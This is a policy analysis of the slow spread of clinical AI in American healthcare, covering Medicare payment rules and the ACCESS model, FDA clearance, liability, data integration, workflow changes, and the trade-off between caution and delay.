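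A tool can also get a code without meeting a standard of clinical effectiveness, according to Kottilil and Navathe in a *Health Affairs* article summarized by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They suggest that Congress may need to let Medicare consider effectiveness when deciding what to pay for.

Medicare sorts hospital outpatient services into groups with similar clinical features and costs, and pays one rate per group. It folds the payment for some software into the payment for the scan or test, so the hospital gets nothing extra for using it. Where Medicare does pay separately, it struggles to set a price. *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software* (Palmer, 2026) describes the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, as good at costing a cotton swab or the wear on a CT scanner. An algorithm is harder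 to price because it may cost millions to develop and almost nothing for each additional use.

In July 2026 CMS proposed an interim payment policy for what it calls "Software as a Medical Service". *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* (Becker's) defines the term as software that analyzes patient data to produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation. *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* (Auble, 2026) reports that the proposal covered 36 codes. CMS wanted to move 21 of them into new-technology groups at roughly their existing rates, and to start paying for ten analyses of laboratory tests in the same way. It also asked whether to pay less when several algorithms appear on one claim, since a hospital could run five programs on one scan and bill for each.

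*Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Medicare recognized the new category in a November payment rule, but officials are still working out how to value some services. CMS has promised a fuller plan for the following year, according to *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). AdvaMed (2026), the device makers' association, complains that the agency has asked for comments on digital medicine for eight years and done little to clarify payment. AdvaMed's members would profit from higher payments, but its complaint about uncertainty is fair.

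Medicare also pays hospitals a temporary supplement for some new technology used on inpatients. In fiscal year 2027, a hospital can receive up to $137.53 per case for BriefCase-Triage, software that flags urgent findings on CT scans, according to the American College of Radiology. Every product that applies for fiscal 2028 or later will have to show that it substantially improves care, because CMS is closing a route that let some products avoid that requirement.

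### Paying for results

In July 2026, CMS also began testing a different approach through a voluntary ten-year program called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). Medicare pays participating organizations for improving the health of people with chronic conditions, and it pays the same amount whether a nurse or an algorithm does the work. The aim, according to CMS's *ACCESS Model Request for Applications*, is to find out whether such payments reduce spending without harming the quality of care.

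The table gives the most an organization can receive per patient, from CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*.

| Conditions | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure | $360 | $180 |
| More serious ones, such as diabetes | $420 | $210 |
| Muscle and joint pain | $180 | none |
| Behavioral health | $180 | $90 |

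Medicare pays $288 of the $360, and the patient owes the other $72, which the organization may waive. Medicare pays half of its share over six months, at $24 a month. It withholds the other $144 until the year is over and the results are available.

To earn the full amount, an organization has to get at least half of its patients to all of their required targets. A patient who starts with a systolic blood pressure of 160 has to reach 145, or get below 130 in a later year if they start that year closer to 130. Patients who drop out count as failures. If patients had three targets and an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, only 51% would meet all three, so an organization that does quite well on each measure could only just qualify for full payment. Medicare can also reduce the payment if patients get similar services from other providers.

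A few ordinary office visits would use up $360, so participants have a strong reason to leave routine monitoring to software. The low rates may also deter organizations that still rely on staff. The first patients won't complete their year until July 2027, so it is too early to tell which effect is larger.

Other recent changes have mixed effects. CMS announced in November 2026 that when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, it will pay 20% less for the cheaper of the two. This slightly reduces the revenue from software that helps doctors bill for both. The same rule increases the rewards for accountable care organizations (ACOs), groups of doctors and hospitals that share in the savings if their patients cost Medicare less than expected. This should give ACOs more reason to buy tools that prevent hospital stays.

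Companies can't be sure that payments will last. CMS planned to stop paying for outside companies to monitor patients remotely, but postponed the change until 2029 after the virtual care industry protested (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). A practice that needs four years to recover the cost of a monitoring program may not start one now.

### How much does payment explain?

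Payment was apparently enough to spread an older diagnostic tool, computer-aided detection, without good evidence that it helped patients. The FDA approved this software, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms, in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002. Most American clinics adopted it. Lehman and colleagues (2015) later compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software and found that it did not improve accuracy.

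Payment may also help explain why 70% of hospitals use AI to predict inpatients' risks. Medicare pays hospitals a mostly fixed sum for each stay, so a hospital that prevents a fall or an infection keeps the money it would have spent on extra treatment. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group cited by Bettelheim, health systems favor administrative AI because its financial benefits are more reliable.

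The main evidence against a purely financial explanation comes from ACOs. In a national survey of 276 organizations with ACO contracts, cited by PHTI, only a third had adopted digital health technology for a common, high-priority chronic condition. Adopters used it alongside traditional care rather than in place of it. A former ACO executive at PHTI's workshop blamed clinicians' resistance to changing how they work. However, most ACOs still bill for each service and receive any savings later, so the survey tests a weaker incentive than full capitation.

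### Regulation and liability

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose or treat disease. Usually the company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. To do this, it has to test the product's accuracy but seldom has to run a trial of its effect on patients' health. In 2016 Congress exempted administrative software. It also exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice and the software doesn't analyze images.

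AI scribes and billing tools do not need FDA clearance, but software that reads scans does. *Oversight Beyond the FDA* (Pennic, 2025) reports that tools the FDA does not regulate still face a patchwork of federal rules, state laws and voluntary standards.

This fits the pattern of fast administrative and slow clinical adoption, but clearance can't be the main obstacle for imaging. Companies have obtained clearance for imaging products more than a thousand times, and doctors still use few of them. Clearance probably matters more for software that would treat patients by itself, where there are few precedents. Alongside ACCESS, the FDA is running a pilot called TEMPO, in which it will not enforce some requirements, including authorization before sale. It expects to choose up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA unveil a digital health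 pilot for chronic conditions*. If those manufacturers' products spread quickly while similar ones don't, that would suggest clearance holds back adoption, although their customers will also have a new source of payment, which could explain some of the difference.

After a medical error, American courts usually ask whether the doctor acted as a competent colleague would have. A doctor who follows bad advice from software can't easily shift the blame to the supplier, and one who overrides good advice may have to explain why. The hospital and the supplier may also be liable, but courts have decided few cases about AI. Ignoring an AI tool is the safer choice while most doctors work without it, but would become the riskier one if the tool became standard practice.

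Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 Americans about AI in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. They identified four influences on whether professionals use a tool their organization provides: their background, their view of the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others. Liability came up repeatedly. One interviewee in medicine pointed out that clinicians carry expensive malpractice insurance and algorithms don't, and would not want to take instructions from software if its maker left the doctor liable.

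Several interviewees were more comfortable with AI for low-stakes administrative work. This fits the spread of AI scribes, whose notes a doctor checks and signs. But only six of the 16 interviewees worked in medicine, and the researchers found some candidates through articles those candidates had published about AI. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what worries clinicians about AI than of how many avoid using it because of those worries.

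### Data and integration

An AI scribe needs little more than a recording of the visit, but a model that warns of sepsis needs a steady supply of test results, vital signs and drug orders from the electronic health record (EHR). The EHR supplier largely controls access to these data and often sells a competing product. Even with access, an outside company may have to adapt its software to each hospital, because two hospitals can record the same blood test under different names.

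Models can also lose accuracy when used at a different hospital from the one where they were trained. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis. A model trained there may treat the order itself as a sign of sepsis. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, the same model would raise many false alarms.

A model can be less useful where a disease is rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. For example, a model might catch 80% of patients with a disease and wrongly flag 10% of those without it. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it would flag 80 of them and 90 others, so 47% of its alerts would be correct. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 have it, the model would flag 16 of them and 98 others, so only 14% of its alerts would be correct and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

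Data problems explain why scribes and medical search engines could spread faster than a new company's sepsis model. They explain less well why imaging AI has spread slowly, since it needs little data beyond the scan, or why predictions about inpatients are widely used, since these need a lot of data. Those predictions spread largely because EHR suppliers already had access to the data and built the predictions into their software.

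### Changing how people work

A hospital can introduce an AI scribe one doctor at a time, but for a sepsis alert it has to decide who receives the alert, how soon someone examines the patient, and who takes over that person's other work. Committees of doctors, nurses, lawyers and IT staff may each have to agree. The software's price can be a small part of the cost. According to PHTI, an organization has to pay for other things before it sees any return, including new roles, retraining and rules on when AI may act alone.

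A badly planned tool can add work. A clinician at PHTI's workshop complained that when AI makes recommendations between visits, doctors have to manage them in time they could spend on billable visits. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, ran a promising program in which staff without clinical licenses, overseen by pharmacists, followed an algorithm to manage patients' blood pressure. It struggled to expand the program, partly because of the investment required and partly because the program had no lasting source of payment. In such cases, problems of organization and payment are hard to separate.

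Doctors also have more freedom than most employees to ignore a tool their employer has bought. Yu and Talwalkar compared how different professions use AI to search and organize documents. Lawyers, journalists and public-sector workers used it widely, but two medical interviewees said doctors seldom used such tools to review patients' histories. The researchers attribute this to doctors' confidence in their own judgment, doubts about what the tools add, fear of liability and concern for the individual patient.

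That finding may already be out of date, since a third of hospitals used AI in 2025 to summarize charts when nurses hand over patients. The interviews also suggest that clinicians warmed to AI as they used it more, especially when their hospital provided a secure version. They preferred chatbots to tools that give a single recommendation, because they could ask a chatbot follow-up questions as they would a colleague.

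### The contrast with finance

Sahni (2023), a McKinsey consultant writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote that AI in healthcare delivery was still in its early stages, while finance and other sectors used it in more advanced ways. Banks get quick feedback from fraud detection, while a hospital may wait years to learn whether an early diagnosis helped. Banks also keep the savings from fraud detection, and their payment records are already digital.

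Even so, few banks let AI agents approve loans or make payments without a person involved. This suggests that responsibility for serious errors slows adoption even when paying for the AI is not a problem.

### Caution and the cost of delay

Slow clinical adoption has sometimes been wise. Hospitals that waited before buying Epic's early sepsis model avoided a product that did badly in an outside test, and clinics that never bought computer-aided detection for mammograms lost no accuracy. A flawed diagnostic model can repeat its mistake at hundreds of hospitals, whereas an error in a note usually affects one patient and the doctor has a chance to correct it. In Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*, Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, argues that even routine prescription renewals sometimes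 need a physician's judgment.

But patients also suffer when hospitals don't use tools that work. AJMC's *Beyond cost, patient safety and physician burnout should factor into AI decisions* cites a sepsis algorithm that reportedly saved about 8,000 lives in one health system over five years. This is much weaker evidence than a trial, because sepsis care may have improved for other reasons. But even if the algorithm saved only a tenth as many people, that would be about 160 lives a year.

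Sahni, Stein and colleagues estimated that wider use of AI could also cut American health spending by 5% to 10%, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars, within about five years. Hospitals have since adopted AI widely, but spending has kept rising. The estimate may have been too optimistic, or the savings may depend on uses of AI that have not spread.

In its November 2026 roadmap for AI in healthcare, CMS sides with those who worry about delay, but it does not require anyone to use AI. It proposes a "better than today" standard, which compares AI with the care patients now get rather than with perfect care. Bettelheim reports that the agency wants to start with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates.

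Another invented example shows when caution is worth the delay. A new hospital alert has a 60% chance of preventing 100 deaths a year and a 40% chance of causing 50, by distracting staff from sicker patients. If every hospital adopts it at once and nobody measures the results, the expected benefit over five years is 200 lives. If half the hospitals try it for a year, researchers compare them with the rest, and all hospitals then use it only if it works, the expected benefit is 260 lives, compared with zero if hospitals wait without trying it.

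Caution therefore saves lives in this example only because it produces evidence. Much of the delay in adopting diagnostic AI produces no evidence. If a hospital doesn't use a promising tool because it can't bill for its use, nobody learns whether the tool works.
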